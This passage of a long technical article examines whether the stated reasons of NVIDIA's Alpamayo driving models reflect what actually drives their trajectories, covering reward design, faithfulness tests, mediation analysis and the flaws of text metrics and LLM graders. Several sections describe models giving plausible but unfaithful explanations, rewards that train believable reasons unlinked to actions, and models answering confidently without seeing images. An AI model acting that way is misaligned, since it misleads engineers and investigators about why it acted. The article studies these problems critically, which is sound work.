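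Other annotation rules shape what the model learns to generate. Annotators should name the immediate cause, so if the car stops behind another car at a red light, they cite the other car. A driving model could learn to generate that explanation while its trajectory responds mainly to the light. Annotators also discard clips of illegal or unsafe driving, so the training text is unlikely to include explanations such as "braking late because the pedestrian went unnoticed", which an engineer would want after a near miss.

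A second annotator checks every human label, and auditors review another 10 to 20 percent. But NVIDIA intends human-verified examples to make up only about a tenth of the data. For the rest, software finds moments when the car's motion changes, and a large vision-language model such as OpenAI's GPT-5 writes the explanation. This model receives the earlier images, the following six seconds of video and the recorded trajectory. It has to find the causes in the first two seconds, but it chooses them after seeing the manoeuvre they are meant to explain. Alpamayo learns from these explanations to generate the reason before the manoeuvre.

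To check the automatic labels, NVIDIA had GPT-5 answer true-or-false questions about the decision, the causes and the connection between them in 2,000 examples. Its answers agreed with human graders 92 percent of the time. The structured texts scored 132.8 percent higher on causal relationships than free-form ones. If the scale has a fixed maximum, the free-form texts must have scored below 43 percent of it, so they were a weak baseline. GPT-5 may also miss the same things as the labelling model, especially if GPT-5 wrote the labels, and the comparison with human graders only partly rules this out. Neither GPT-5 nor the human graders could know why the human driver acted.

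### Three stages of training

NVIDIA first teaches the vision-language model to produce trajectories, then fine-tunes it on 700,000 video segments with chain-of-causation texts. The researchers acknowledge four weaknesses of this fine-tuning stage. The model may copy errors in the automatic labels, or memorise common reasoning patterns that don't carry over to new situations. It may also cite causes that are not in the scene, and its text may contradict its trajectory.

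The third stage is reinforcement learning. For each scene, the model generates several pairs of text and trajectory, and training favours the pairs whose reward is above the group's average. A pair's advantage is its reward minus that average, so four pairs that score 3, 2, 2 and 1 have advantages of 1, 0, 0 and −1. NVIDIA's formula weights each pair by exp(β × advantage), where β sets how strongly training favours the best pairs. With β = 1, the best pair gets about 53 percent of the weight and the worst about 7 percent. A penalty also keeps the model from drifting too far from the version it started with.

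The reward has three parts. One is a score from 0 to 5 for reasoning quality, which another large model gives after comparing the generated text with the reference text and an image of the scene. Another measures trajectory quality and penalises distance from the human driver's path, collisions and jerky motion.

The third part rewards agreement between the text and the trajectory. Software converts the trajectory into simple motions, such as "gentle decelerate" or "steer left", and extracts the intended manoeuvre from the text. The reward is 1 if the two match in both speed and steering, and 0 if they don't or if the software can't identify a manoeuvre in the text.

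In the pedestrian scene, a braking trajectory would get a consistency reward of 1 with either "slowing for the pedestrian" or "slowing for the red light", even if there were no light. The reasoning score would probably penalise the invented light, since the reference text names the pedestrian. But neither reward tests whether the pedestrian caused the trajectory, so together they can train a model to give a believable reason and a matching manoeuvre without making the manoeuvre depend on the reason. Later projects have tried other consistency rewards.

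### NVIDIA's results

NVIDIA compared three models with 0.5 billion parameters (weights), each fine-tuned on the same kind of video. The first learned to output only a trajectory, the second also named the manoeuvre, and the third, Alpamayo-R1, generated a reason. All three received the planned route. The error is the ADE in metres over six seconds, for the best of six plans:

| What the model learned to output | Error on ordinary scenes | Error on difficult scenes |
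|---|---|---|
| Trajectory only | 0.834 | 0.994 |
| Manoeuvre and trajectory | 0.821 | 0.928 |
| Reason and trajectory | 0.794 | 0.868 |

The headline gain of 12 percent comes from the difficult scenes, where the error fell from 0.994 to 0.868. About half of that improvement came from naming the manoeuvre, without generating any reason. Learning the reasons seemed to help further. But these are three separately trained networks, and the third could have learned better visual features from the explanations without relying on the text while driving. Independent testers have since tested that reliance more directly by deleting or rewriting the text inside a single model.

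Scoring only the best of six plans also overstates the performance of all three models, because a car can follow only one plan and has no recorded human path to help it choose.

The closed-loop test ran 75 difficult 20-second scenarios in NVIDIA's own simulator, AlpaSim. Other road users followed their recorded paths and did not react to the car. The rate of driving off the road fell from 17 percent for the trajectory-only model to 11 percent for Alpamayo-R1, and the rate of close encounters fell from 4 to 3 percent. The October 2025 version of *Alpamayo-R1* presents the drop in close encounters as a 25 percent reduction, but one percentage point is less than one scenario out of 75, and the reported uncertainty was 2 to 3 points. The distance driven between incidents that were the car's fault hardly changed, with scores of 0.86 and 0.87. The abstract of the January 2026 revision claims a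 35 percent reduction in close encounters instead and no longer gives a figure for driving off the road.

The effect of reinforcement learning on agreement is larger. NVIDIA tested it on a model with 0.5 billion parameters, using the most likely of six outputs for each scene:

| Training | ADE (metres) | Reasoning score (0 to 5) | Agreement of text and trajectory | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
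| Fine-tuning only | 2.12 | 3.1 | 0.62 | 6.9% |
| Plus reasoning reward | 2.19 | 4.5 | 0.53 | 5.8% |
| Plus reasoning and agreement rewards | 1.92 | 4.5 | 0.85 | 6.2% |
| Plus reasoning, agreement and safety rewards | 1.94 | 4.4 | 0.83 | 3.7% |

After fine-tuning alone, the text and the trajectory often disagreed. In one example, the text described the car stopping at a stop sign and then accelerating, but in the trajectory the car stopped halfway and never restarted.

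Rewarding only the quality of the reasoning text raised the reasoning score by 45 percent but lowered agreement between the text and the trajectory from 0.62 to 0.53. A reviewer who read only the text would have seen the improvement and missed the drop in agreement. Adding the agreement reward raised agreement to 0.85, which is 37 percent above the original 0.62 and is the gain reported in NVIDIA's abstract.

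Training directly on the measured quantity would be expected to produce some of these gains. NVIDIA scored reasoning with the same kind of critic that supplied the reward, and the agreement score measures what the agreement reward targets. The lower ADE and the fall in close encounters are better evidence that the driving improved, although the trajectory reward also covered distance from the human path and collisions.

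NVIDIA produced all these figures itself, mostly on its own driving data. It kept the test and training regions separate, which makes it less likely that the models had memorised the test streets. For the road test, NVIDIA reports that the car drove through complex urban traffic without human intervention, but gives no distance or number of drives.

### Different models under one name

The numbers in the paper don't necessarily apply to the downloadable models. NVIDIA's *LLM Info*, a fact sheet last updated in August 2026, says Alpamayo is "not a single model" and uses the names 1 Nano, 1.5 Nano and 2 Super. The first downloadable version has also been called Alpamayo R1 10B and Alpamayo 1. Its model card, NVIDIA's *Alpamayo R1 10B* (2025), uses both names and dates its release to 3 December 2025.

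Alpamayo 1 has a backbone of 8.2 billion parameters and an action expert of 2.3 billion, which makes it about twenty times the size of the model in the reinforcement-learning table. It also appears to have been trained without reinforcement learning. *NVIDIA Alpamayo*, an unofficial guide by kvynlim on a personal website, lists that stage only for version 1.5, and independent testers also describe the released R1 weights as lacking it. If it wasn't trained that way, a test of Alpamayo 1 can't show whether the agreement reward works. The guide repeats the 45 and 37 percent gains under version 1.5, but NVIDIA measured them on the small research model.

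NVIDIA's *Alpamayo 1.5 10B* (2026), the model card for the March 2026 release, does confirm that this version was trained with reinforcement learning. It also lists a newer backbone, Cosmos-Reason2, and support for navigation instructions, varying numbers of cameras, and user questions. So if Alpamayo 1 and 1.5 behave differently when testers edit their text, reinforcement learning is only one possible explanation.

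| Model | Date | Parameters | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research models in *Alpamayo-R1* | October 2025 | 0.5 to 7 billion | Yes, on a 0.5-billion model |
| Alpamayo 1 (R1 weights) | December 2025 | 10 billion | Apparently not |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | March 2026 | 10 billion | Yes |
| Alpamayo 2 Super | August 2026 | 34 billion | Yes |
| Alpamayo 2 Edge | November 2026 | 2-billion backbone plus action expert | Yes, in closed-loop simulation |

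NVIDIA trained *Alpamayo 2 Super* on about 115,000 hours of driving and 3.7 million chain-of-causation texts, according to its 2026 model card. The example programs use six cameras, which cover the area behind the car that the research model's cameras missed. Besides producing trajectories and reasons, the model can name manoeuvres, answer questions about a scene and label new training data. If it has learned to misjudge what counts as a cause, its labels could spread that error to other driving models.

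### Outside the car and inside it

In January 2026, NVIDIA described the Alpamayo models as teachers for smaller systems "rather than running directly in-vehicle". The hardware needs of Alpamayo 2 Super fit that description. In one test it used about 72,000 MiB of memory on an H100, a data-centre processor, and the model card describes its use in the cloud. Verdict's *Nvidia rolls out 32bn-parameter Alpamayo 2 Super for robotaxis* reports that developers can distil it into compressed models for vehicles by training smaller networks on its outputs.

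Alpamayo 2 Edge, announced on 10 November 2026, is NVIDIA's own in-vehicle model. It runs on the DRIVE AGX Thor computer and produces both reasons and trajectories. Marco Pavone and Boris Ivanovic report in NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) that reinforcement learning in simulation improved the model's closed-loop driving by 48.9 percent over the best version without it. Because NVIDIA used the same model, AlpaJudge, to evaluate the reasons, select training examples and supply rewards, high AlpaJudge scores for 2 Edge would need confirmation from a different grader.

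The Edge model generates reasons only when it needs them. In the research model, generating the text took 70 of the 99 milliseconds, so a plan without text would have taken 29. An AI-generated summary on NVIDIA's page gives 160 to 190 milliseconds for 2 Edge on the onboard computer. A car at 10 m/s travels up to 1.9 metres in that time. Skipping the text in routine traffic saves computation but, as with AdaThinkDrive, leaves no stated reason in the log for those moments.

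The release of an onboard model doesn't show that any production car uses it. NVIDIA also lets companies deploy models distilled from 2 Super commercially without further permission, and a distilled model doesn't have to generate text. If the Mercedes-Benz CLA, a production car with NVIDIA driving software, is linked to Alpamayo, the car may run a reasoning VLA, or its driving network may only have learned from one during development. Telling these apart would require documentation of the installed software that shows which network produces the trajectory and whether that network generates a reason first.

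## What separates a plausible reason from the true cause?

Even if a manufacturer's documents show that a car's software generates a reason before each trajectory, that reason may not have influenced the plan. It might only be what any onlooker would have written. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) say researchers should judge an explanation's plausibility (whether it convinces people) separately from its faithfulness (whether it accurately reflects how the model reached its output).

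They wrote about language software, but one of their examples closely resembles the separate explainers described earlier, which learn from explanations that people wrote. The text these explainers produce will tend to be plausible, but nothing in the training makes it faithful.

In another example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a reason, and believes the model made the prediction for that reason. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful reason may be the worst case here. A crash investigator could be in the same position.

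Reading the explanation more closely wouldn't show whether it matches the model's process. People who could judge that would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation.

### Text that improves driving

A reason can also be useful without being faithful. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) calls reasoning functional if it improves the driving, and faithful if it reflects the process that selected the action. NVIDIA found that a model planned better after learning to generate reasons, which is evidence only that the reasons were functional.

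A car can also give faithful reasons and still drive badly. If it keeps braking for signposts because its model mistakes them for pedestrians, the stated reason "braking for a pedestrian" may be faithful, but the braking is unnecessary.

Foutter and colleagues used 200 driving samples to test whether better explanations go with better trajectories. They compared an Alpamayo model that had only been fine-tuned with one that had also been trained with reinforcement learning. An annotator judged whether the two models' explanations differed in substance and whether each fitted the scene. Reinforcement learning often brought the trajectory closer to the human driver's even when the explanation stayed much the same or got worse. The researchers call the link between the two weak and inconclusive. The annotator could see whether an explanation fitted the road but not whether the trajectory depended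 on it, so the comparison is better evidence about usefulness than about faithfulness.

### A cause or an accurate report

"Slowing for the pedestrian" can be true of the model in two ways. The text may be a mediator, so that the pedestrian leads to the text and the text leads to the braking. Or the pedestrian may affect the trajectory directly through the images, while the text accurately reports that effect. In the second case the text is like a fuel gauge, which can be accurate even though the engine would run the same without it.

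Manalu and colleagues treat whether an explanation is an accurate report and whether it is a mediator, meaning that it influences the plan, as separate properties, and each needs its own test. Rewriting the text tests only whether it is a mediator. If an engineer replaces "pedestrian" with "the road is clear" and the plan stays the same, the text didn't influence the plan in that scene, but it may still have been an accurate report.

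To check a stated reason, an engineer has to change the road scene. In an example from Foutter and colleagues, a fallen tree blocks the lane, and the model changes lanes and gives the tree as its reason. Without the tree, the car should continue straight. But a model could pass this test even if it never used the text to produce its trajectory, because the tree could affect the text and the trajectory separately.

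The results for the pedestrian scene would be:

| What the tester changes | Text is a mediator | Text is an accurate report | Text is only plausible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaces "pedestrian" with "road clear", same images | Plan changes | Plan stays the same | Plan stays the same |
| Erases the pedestrian and lets the model generate new text | Text and plan change | Text and plan change | Text changes, plan stays the same |

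A thorough tester would also remove objects that the explanation doesn't mention. If removing a parked van changes the plan but the explanation still lists the pedestrian as the only reason, the explanation is incomplete.

Both kinds of test come from research on language models. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham and colleagues cut a model's reasoning short or inserted mistakes to see whether the answer changed. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues altered the input instead. They found that biasing cues could shift answers by up to 36 percent without appearing in the reasoning, according to *VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026). In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues also changed cues in the input and checked whether the explanation reflected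 them.

Driving researchers borrowed these designs but had to change the scoring, which was made for multiple-choice answers that either change or don't. A trajectory can shift by any amount, so testers also have to decide how large a shift matters.

### How much of the braking passes through the text

A text can also carry part of an effect, just as a drug can help patients both directly and by leading them to take aspirin, which has its own effect on the disease. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013) uses this example to define how much of a total effect passes through an intermediate step.

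For a driving model, let Y(x, c) be the planned speed four seconds ahead, given the images x and the text c. The images show either a pedestrian (x₁) or an empty road (x₀). The text is either what the model generates when it sees the pedestrian (c₁) or what it generates on the empty road (c₀). With invented numbers, an engineer who runs all four combinations might find:

| Images | Text names a pedestrian (c₁) | Text says the road is clear (c₀) |
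|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian (x₁) | 2 m/s | 2.5 m/s |
| Empty road (x₀) | 9 m/s | 10 m/s |

When the model uses its own text, the pedestrian lowers the planned speed from 10 to 2 m/s. That drop divides as follows:

- Total effect: Y(x₁, c₁) − Y(x₀, c₀) = 2 − 10 = −8 m/s
- Direct effect, bypassing the text: Y(x₁, c₀) − Y(x₀, c₀) = 2.5 − 10 = −7.5 m/s
- Indirect effect, through the text: Y(x₁, c₁) − Y(x₁, c₀) = 2 − 2.5 = −0.5 m/s

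The direct effect is the drop in speed when the pedestrian appears in the images but the text from the empty road is kept. The indirect effect is the further drop when the pedestrian stays in the images and only the text changes. So 7.5 m/s of the 8 m/s drop bypasses the text, and 0.5 m/s, about 6 percent, passes through it.

The engineer could also change the text first, while the images still show an empty road. The speed then falls from 10 to 9 m/s, so the indirect effect is 1 m/s. Adding the pedestrian to the images lowers the speed from 9 to 2 m/s, so the direct effect is 7 m/s. The total is still 8 m/s, but the text's share has doubled.

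Daniel, De Stavola and colleagues (2014), in *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators*, explain that both splits are valid. They differ because the text and the images interact. Once the images show a pedestrian, the model plans to go slowly, so the text can lower the planned speed only a little more. The difference, which statisticians call the mediated interaction, is 2 − 2.5 − 9 + 10 = 0.5 m/s.

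Daniel and colleagues describe the choice between the splits as somewhat arbitrary in many settings. For a car, the purpose of the test can decide which one to use. Explaining why the car braked for a particular pedestrian requires the split calculated with her present, while checking whether a false sentence could slow the car for no reason requires the one calculated with the road empty.

The interaction can be much larger than in this example. Ikram and VanderWeele (2015), in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction*, describe damage that leads to disease only while its original cause persists. Acid reflux can inflame the oesophagus, and the inflammation can lead to cancer, but the damage heals if the reflux stops. A driving model could work similarly if the word "pedestrian" made its planner use part of the image that it would otherwise ignore. The planned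 speed would be 2 m/s with both the pedestrian and the word, and 10 m/s if either or both were missing. The whole 8 m/s drop would depend on the word, but testers who only inserted "pedestrian" on empty roads would see no effect.

These quantities are hard to measure in medicine because, as Pearl notes, the same patients would have to go through the trial both with and without the treatment. They are easy to measure in a driving model, because an engineer can run the same frame four times with the same random numbers and record the four speeds. In a closed-loop test, however, the first altered plan moves the car to a different place, so the images also change and the comparison is less controlled.

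Averages over many scenes can hide how the text's effect varies between them. An average indirect effect of 0.5 m/s could mean that the text slows the car slightly in every scene, or that it causes the full 8 m/s drop in one scene out of sixteen and does nothing in the rest. In the second case, a safety engineer would want to know which scene was affected.

### Braking because the car was already braking

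If the explanation does not influence the trajectory, it is accurate only if it names the inputs that do. Imitation learning can make those inputs hard to guess, because the model learns which inputs correlate with the driver's actions, and recorded drives rarely show which of them the driver was responding to.

de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, illustrate this with two imagined networks of the same design. One receives an image of the road and the dashboard, including a light that comes on when the driver brakes. The other receives the same image with the dashboard covered. Both do well on the recordings, but the first has learned to brake when the light is on. On the road it fails to brake for a pedestrian, because the light comes on only after braking has begun. The second network has less information and drives better.

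A model can predict a driver's actions accurately from the car's ego history, the record of its recent motion and actions, without learning what causes them. Suppose a recorded drive has 1,000 frames, and the driver brakes four times for 25 frames each. A model that repeats the previous frame's action is wrong only when braking starts and when it ends. It makes eight errors, so it is 99.2 percent accurate, but it misses all four moments when the car needed to start braking.

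de Haan and colleagues point to an earlier experiment in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V* that fits this pattern. Two networks of the same design learned to drive, one with the car's past positions and one without. The network with the history predicted held-out human driving better, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 0.83 against 0.99. When the networks drove, it covered about half the distance and had an average of 6.5 collisions against 3.4. The collision counts varied widely, so the exact ratio means little, but de Haan and colleagues found the same reversal in their own tests. In the game Pong, they put a number on the screen that showed the previous action. The network's predictions on held-out examples improved, but it played worse.

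*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this repetition of earlier actions the copycat problem. *GABRIL* (2025), which uses human gaze recordings to guide a network towards the right parts of an image, still describes causal confusion as common. The networks in the 2019 experiments were far simpler than current VLAs, and reinforcement learning in simulation may discourage copying, because a car that never starts to brake will crash. But Alpamayo receives the ego history and first learns to drive by imitation, so the problem could affect it too.

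Stated reasons can hide this kind of shortcut, as in the earlier example of a car that was already slowing when its explanation mentioned a pedestrian. A model can learn from the same clip both to write about the pedestrian and to keep slowing whenever its speed is falling.

The sentence about the pedestrian might be partly right. If the model first braked because it saw her, she caused the motion that it is now copying. But if she steps back onto the kerb, a model that responds to her will speed up again, while a model that copies its own past will keep braking. A tester can tell them apart by erasing the pedestrian from the images, keeping a history of falling speed, and checking whether the car still brakes. The tester can also leave her in the images, supply a history of steady speed, and check whether the car starts to brake.

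### When every step fits the next

Some models generate several steps of text before the trajectory. It is tempting to trust a model if each step follows sensibly from the last, and Foutter and colleagues work out what that would prove. Their model generates a description of the scene (c₁), a justification (c₂) and a named manoeuvre (c₃), followed by the trajectory a. In an ordinary VLA, every step can depend on the images and other inputs x as well as on all the earlier text:

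p(a, c | x) = p(c₁ | x) × p(c₂ | c₁, x) × p(c₃ | c₁, c₂, x) × p(a | c₁, c₂, c₃, x)

In their strictest version of faithful reasoning, each step depends only on the one before it:

p(a, c | x) = p(c₁ | x) × p(c₂ | c₁) × p(c₃ | c₂) × p(a | c₃)

Here x appears only in the first factor, so the images can affect the trajectory only through the text. If a tester changes the manoeuvre from "keep lane" to "turn right", the car must plan a right turn, whatever the cameras show. The researchers call a model that meets this condition mechanistically faithful. In the pedestrian example, such a model would plan to drive at 10 m/s towards a visible pedestrian if the road was clear according to its text.

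Few capable driving models could meet the condition. "Yield to the pedestrian" doesn't specify how far away the pedestrian is or how the road curves, and a planner needs both to place its waypoints. Alpamayo's action expert can get both from the images. Under a more realistic standard, the text would determine whether the car yields, and the images would determine where it stops.

Since the strict condition is hard to test and train for, Foutter and colleagues turn to consistency. They check five pairs:

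- the scene and its description
- the description and the justification
- the justification and the manoeuvre
- the manoeuvre and the trajectory
- the justification and the trajectory

Each pair scores 1 if it fits and 0 if it doesn't. The overall score is the product of the five, so one mismatch makes it 0. If each pair fitted 95 percent of the time and the failures were independent, only about 77 percent of outputs would pass.

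They argue that a mechanistically faithful model must always pass if a perfect judge scores it. In such a model, each step comes only from the step before, so its content must be traceable to that step. A mismatch would show that something else had influenced the result. For example, if the text contains "yield" but the trajectory speeds up, the trajectory must have come from something other than that word.

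This argument assumes that a step generated from another step also fits its meaning. But a badly trained model might speed up whenever its text contained "yield", so that the word caused the motion and contradicted it. Consistency is therefore necessary only if the text is supposed to affect the driving through its ordinary meaning. Readers would expect it to, but a test of cause and effect doesn't guarantee that it does.

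Foutter and colleagues say explicitly that passing all five checks doesn't prove mediation. In the pedestrian scene, the description, justification, manoeuvre and trajectory could all be consistent even if the model computed the trajectory from the images alone. They use the checks to train a critic called Pinocchio, which can filter out some unfaithful text but can't guarantee that the rest is faithful.

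### Disputes over the tests

Interventions can mislead too, especially when there is more than one good reason to stop. Suppose the pedestrian steps out while the traffic light is red, and either would be enough to stop the car. If a tester only erases the pedestrian or only turns the light green, the car still stops. Changing one thing at a time would therefore suggest that neither matters, although "stopping for the pedestrian" seems a fair explanation.

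Jacovi and Goldberg describe two measures from earlier research. Comprehensiveness is how much the output changes when the cited parts of the input are removed, and sufficiency is how well those parts produce the output on their own. The pedestrian would score low on comprehensiveness, because the car would still stop if the pedestrian were removed, but high on sufficiency, because the pedestrian alone would make the car stop. The tester would also need to remove both causes together to confirm that the car then drives on.

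Text and images can overlap in the same way. Nguyen and colleagues warn that a strong visual signal may mask a real contribution from the text. If a stopped car fills the lane ahead, the images alone may make the model brake, regardless of the text. Finding no effect from the text shows that it wasn't needed in that scene, but it might still determine the model's action when a pedestrian is half hidden behind a van.

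The edits may also give the model inputs unlike those it was trained on. In training, the text "road clear" would rarely have appeared with a pedestrian in front of the car. A changed trajectory might therefore come from the unfamiliar input and reveal little about normal driving. The mediation formulas can't avoid this, since the 2.5 and 9 m/s in the example both come from text that contradicts the images.

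Testers can control for part of the problem. Nguyen and colleagues first put the model's own text back unchanged, to check that the editing procedure itself doesn't move the trajectory. Manalu and colleagues also reword the text without changing its meaning and subtract the effect of the rewording. If a false sentence moved the plan by 0.9 metres and a rewording moved it by 0.6, only 0.3 metres would count as an effect of meaning. But a reworded true sentence still fits the images, so the subtraction doesn't remove any confusion caused by a false sentence contradicting them.

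Unfamiliar images can also distort the results. Nguyen and colleagues tested Alpamayo models in the CARLA simulator, although the models had learned from real roads. The researchers think this mismatch probably weakened the models' vision and gave the text more influence than it would have on a real street, so they treat their effect sizes as upper limits.

The last dispute is about what an explanation may leave out. Manalu and colleagues note recent warnings that failing to mention an influential factor doesn't settle whether the reasoning is faithful. A human driver who says "I braked for the pedestrian" doesn't mention the dry road or her own speed, though both affected how hard she braked. Jacovi and Goldberg similarly argue that all explanations are approximations and lose some information.

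A plausible reason names a true cause only if the factor it names made a difference to what the car did. If the car brakes because of both a pedestrian and its own falling speed, an explanation that names only the pedestrian is incomplete. If the car would have braked in the same way without her, and nothing else in the scene called for a stop, that explanation is false. An incomplete reason may satisfy a passenger, but an engineer needs to know that the car's recent speed also influenced the braking before changing the model.

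Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want researchers to measure how faithful a method is instead of declaring it faithful or unfaithful. They suggest doing this for particular models and tasks, or for groups of similar inputs. For a driving model, that could mean relying on its stated reasons when it follows another car in daylight but not when it approaches a crossing at night.

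## What do text scores and human ratings of explanations measure?

Researchers usually score driving explanations by comparing the generated text with a reference sentence that a person wrote, or by asking people to rate it. A high score can mean that the text resembles the reference, that it describes the road correctly, or that people feel comfortable with it. Most published scores don't measure faithfulness, which is whether the stated reason is why the car acted as it did.

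### Counting shared words

The oldest scores come from research on translation and summaries. They count the n-grams, or runs of n neighbouring words, that a generated text shares with a reference text. *DriveLM* (Sima, Renz and colleagues, 2023), which presents a large set of questions and answers about driving scenes, describes the common versions. BLEU measures the share of generated n-grams that also appear in the reference. ROUGE-L looks for the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order. METEOR also gives credit for synonyms and shared word stems. CIDEr gives more weight to n-grams that are rare in the dataset, so "pedestrian" usually counts for more than "the".

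Suppose the reference explanation for the pedestrian scene is "the car slows because a pedestrian is crossing the road". One model incorrectly generates "the car slows because a cyclist is crossing the road", while another correctly generates "braking for a woman on foot in the road".

| Found in the reference | Wrong reason (cyclist) | Right reason (woman on foot) |
|---|---|---|
| Single words | 9 of 10 | 3 of 9 |
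| Two-word runs | 7 of 9 | 1 of 8 |
| Three-word runs | 5 of 8 | 0 of 7 |
| Four-word runs | 3 of 7 | 0 of 6 |
| BLEU | 0.66 | 0 |

The usual form of BLEU multiplies the four fractions and takes the fourth root, so the wrong reason gets 0.66 and the right one gets nothing. (BLEU also penalises texts that are shorter than the reference, but that makes no difference here.)

CIDEr's weighting doesn't solve the problem. In *LingoQA*, Marcu, Chen and colleagues (2023), a team at Wayve, published a test set of 500 questions about short driving clips, each with two human answers. Some of their examples, shortened here, show the same failure:

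| Question | Human answer | Model's answer | CIDEr |
|---|---|---|---|
| What colour are the traffic lights? | Green | Red | 329 |
| Should the car accelerate, and why? | No, a vehicle ahead is stopping | No, the car is already at the speed limit | 178 |
| What is the car doing, and why? | Stop, red light | Stopping because the lights for going straight are red | 19 |
| How many cars are going the same way? | None | There are no cars | 0.1 |

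The wrong reason about the speed limit scored more than nine times as high as the right reason about the red light. The 15 models that Marcu and colleagues scored had average CIDEr values between 39 and 67, so an answer with a single wrong colour could still get an outstanding score.

### Language models as graders

Marcu and colleagues therefore trained a small language model, Lingo-Judge, to grade answers. It receives the question, the generated answer and one of the two human answers, and outputs the probability that the generated answer is correct. It does this with each human answer and keeps the higher probability. In the examples above, it gave the two wrong answers probabilities of 0.05 and 0.31, and the two right ones 0.95 and 0.96.

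Lingo-Judge's scores had a rank correlation of 0.95 with human ratings, compared with 0.94 for GPT-4 as a grader, 0.85 for CIDEr and 0.84 for BLEU. These correlations are based on average scores for 15 models and two groups of human labellers. They show that Lingo-Judge ranks models much as people do, but not how well it assesses a single sentence, which is what a crash investigator would have to do.

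Lingo-Judge's verdicts matched people's on 95 percent of individual answers held out of its training, but on 65 percent of answers from Fuyu, a model whose style was unfamiliar. Lingo-Judge rated 45 percent of Fuyu's answers correct, while people gave them an average score of 18 percent. Marcu and colleagues report that Lingo-Judge tends to overrate long, mostly incorrect answers.

Lingo-Judge makes some errors because it never receives the video. It accepted an answer that no vehicles had stopped at the zebra crossing, although there was no zebra crossing. People accepted the stated reason that the car was slowing to keep a safe distance from a cyclist, but Lingo-Judge rejected it.

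Other researchers use a general-purpose chatbot to grade explanations. Sima and colleagues asked ChatGPT-3.5 to score generated answers from 0 to 100 "based on the correct answer". Their published prompt contains the reference answer and the generated answer but no image.

The score a language model gives an answer depends heavily on what else the prompt contains. In *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025) had GPT-3.5 grade the same answer with three different prompts. The answer scored 86 when the prompt contained the correct answer and a marking scheme, 65 when they added the question, and 60 when they also described the objects in the scene. Scores from different prompts are therefore hard to compare.

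GPT-4 can also score answers too highly. In one of Marcu and colleagues' examples, it gave an answer credit for mentioning a traffic light, even though the answer got the colour wrong. The prompt presented the answers as students' work and included instructions to show empathy and reward partly correct answers.

### Good scores with black images

Xie and colleagues also tested how well models could score without any view of the road. Their benchmark, DriveBench, uses 200 frames from DriveLM and 1,261 questions on four tasks:

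- perception: what nearby objects are and how they are moving
- prediction: what those objects will do next
- planning: what the car should do
- behaviour: how the car itself will steer and how fast it will go

Twelve vision-language models answered the questions with normal images, then with 15 kinds of damaged image, including fog, motion blur and failed cameras, and finally with completely black images. GPT-3.5 graded the answers from 0 to 100. Averaging the published scores over the twelve models gives:

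| Task | Normal images | Damaged images | Black images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 24.3 | 23.6 | 23.0 |
| Prediction | 40.7 | 37.8 | 24.4 |
| Planning | 51.9 | 52.2 | 47.4 |
| Behaviour | 38.6 | 37.0 | 29.6 |

Planning answers are the closest to stated reasons, and their scores fell by only about 9 percent when black images replaced the normal ones. GPT-4o scored 75.8 for planning with normal images and 73.2 with black ones. A model trained for driving with Sima and colleagues' method fell from 68.7 to 65.2. Four of the twelve models scored higher with black images than with normal ones.

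Xie and colleagues attribute this to general knowledge. A model trained on a lot of text about driving can answer "maintain a safe distance" or "be cautious" without an image, and the advice will fit almost any street. The questions also gave clues by naming the camera and the object's position in the image. For example, an object in the middle of the front camera's view is probably going straight ahead.

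The effect of replacing the images with black ones depends on the task and the model, although Xie and colleagues describe the scores as close to normal. The same driving-trained model's prediction score fell from 44.3 to 4.7. On multiple-choice perception questions, GPT-4o was right 59 percent of the time with or without images, but three of the seven models in that comparison dropped by 20 to 37 percentage points. The multiple-choice results for behaviour provide little evidence, because most models scored close to chance even with normal images.

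The models rarely mentioned that they couldn't see. When the question mentioned the damage, such as a camera failure, some replied that they could not determine what an object was doing. This lowered the accuracy of one model, LLaVA-NeXT, by about 20 percentage points on average, even though declining to answer was more honest than guessing.

DriveBench shows that a good text score is weak evidence that the text came from the images, and even weaker evidence that it came from whatever determined the driving. It can't show that a current VLA ignores its cameras, because the models it tested date from 2024 or earlier, ten of the twelve were general-purpose, and none had to produce a trajectory in the test.

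### Why a reference sentence can't reveal the cause

Text scores are computed without the trajectory or the model's internal process, a more basic problem that better images and better judges wouldn't fix. A score can be written as S(c, r), where c is the generated text and r is the reference. Some judges also receive the question or a description of the scene.

Suppose two models both generate the explanation "slowing for the pedestrian". One slows because of the pedestrian, and the other because its record of the car's recent motion shows the car already slowing. Any score computed only from the explanation and the reference text will be the same for both models, because both texts are the same. Adding more references or using a more accurate judge can't distinguish the models.

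As with BDD-X, the references describe someone else's reasons. Wayve's staff wrote the LingoQA test answers about four-second clips, and DriveLM's annotators filled in question templates for frames from recorded drives. One sample answer in DriveLM gives "to keep a safe distance" as the reason for slowing, which a model could generate without seeing the road.

DriveLM also has a simulated part, where the references are more likely to be true. A hand-written program drives the car, and software generates the answers partly from the rules that the program triggered. If the program brakes because of its pedestrian rule, the reference can state the real cause. But the model under test may brake in the same scene for a different reason.

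A faithful reason can even lower a model's text score. If the reference is "slowing for the junction", a model that mistakes a signpost for a pedestrian, brakes and reports a pedestrian gets a low score, while a model with the same fault that generates "slowing for the junction" gets a high one. A developer who chose between them by text score would pick the second model, whose explanation doesn't reveal the fault.

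One of Xie and colleagues' examples comes close to this. They gave GPT-4o an image with artificial motion blur and asked about the car's behaviour. It answered that the car was driving fast, which matched the reference. The judge gave the answer 100 out of 100 and praised its reasoning from clues in the environment. The researchers think the blur led GPT-4o to that answer. If they are right, the judge in this one case gave a perfect score to an answer that came from the artificial blur.

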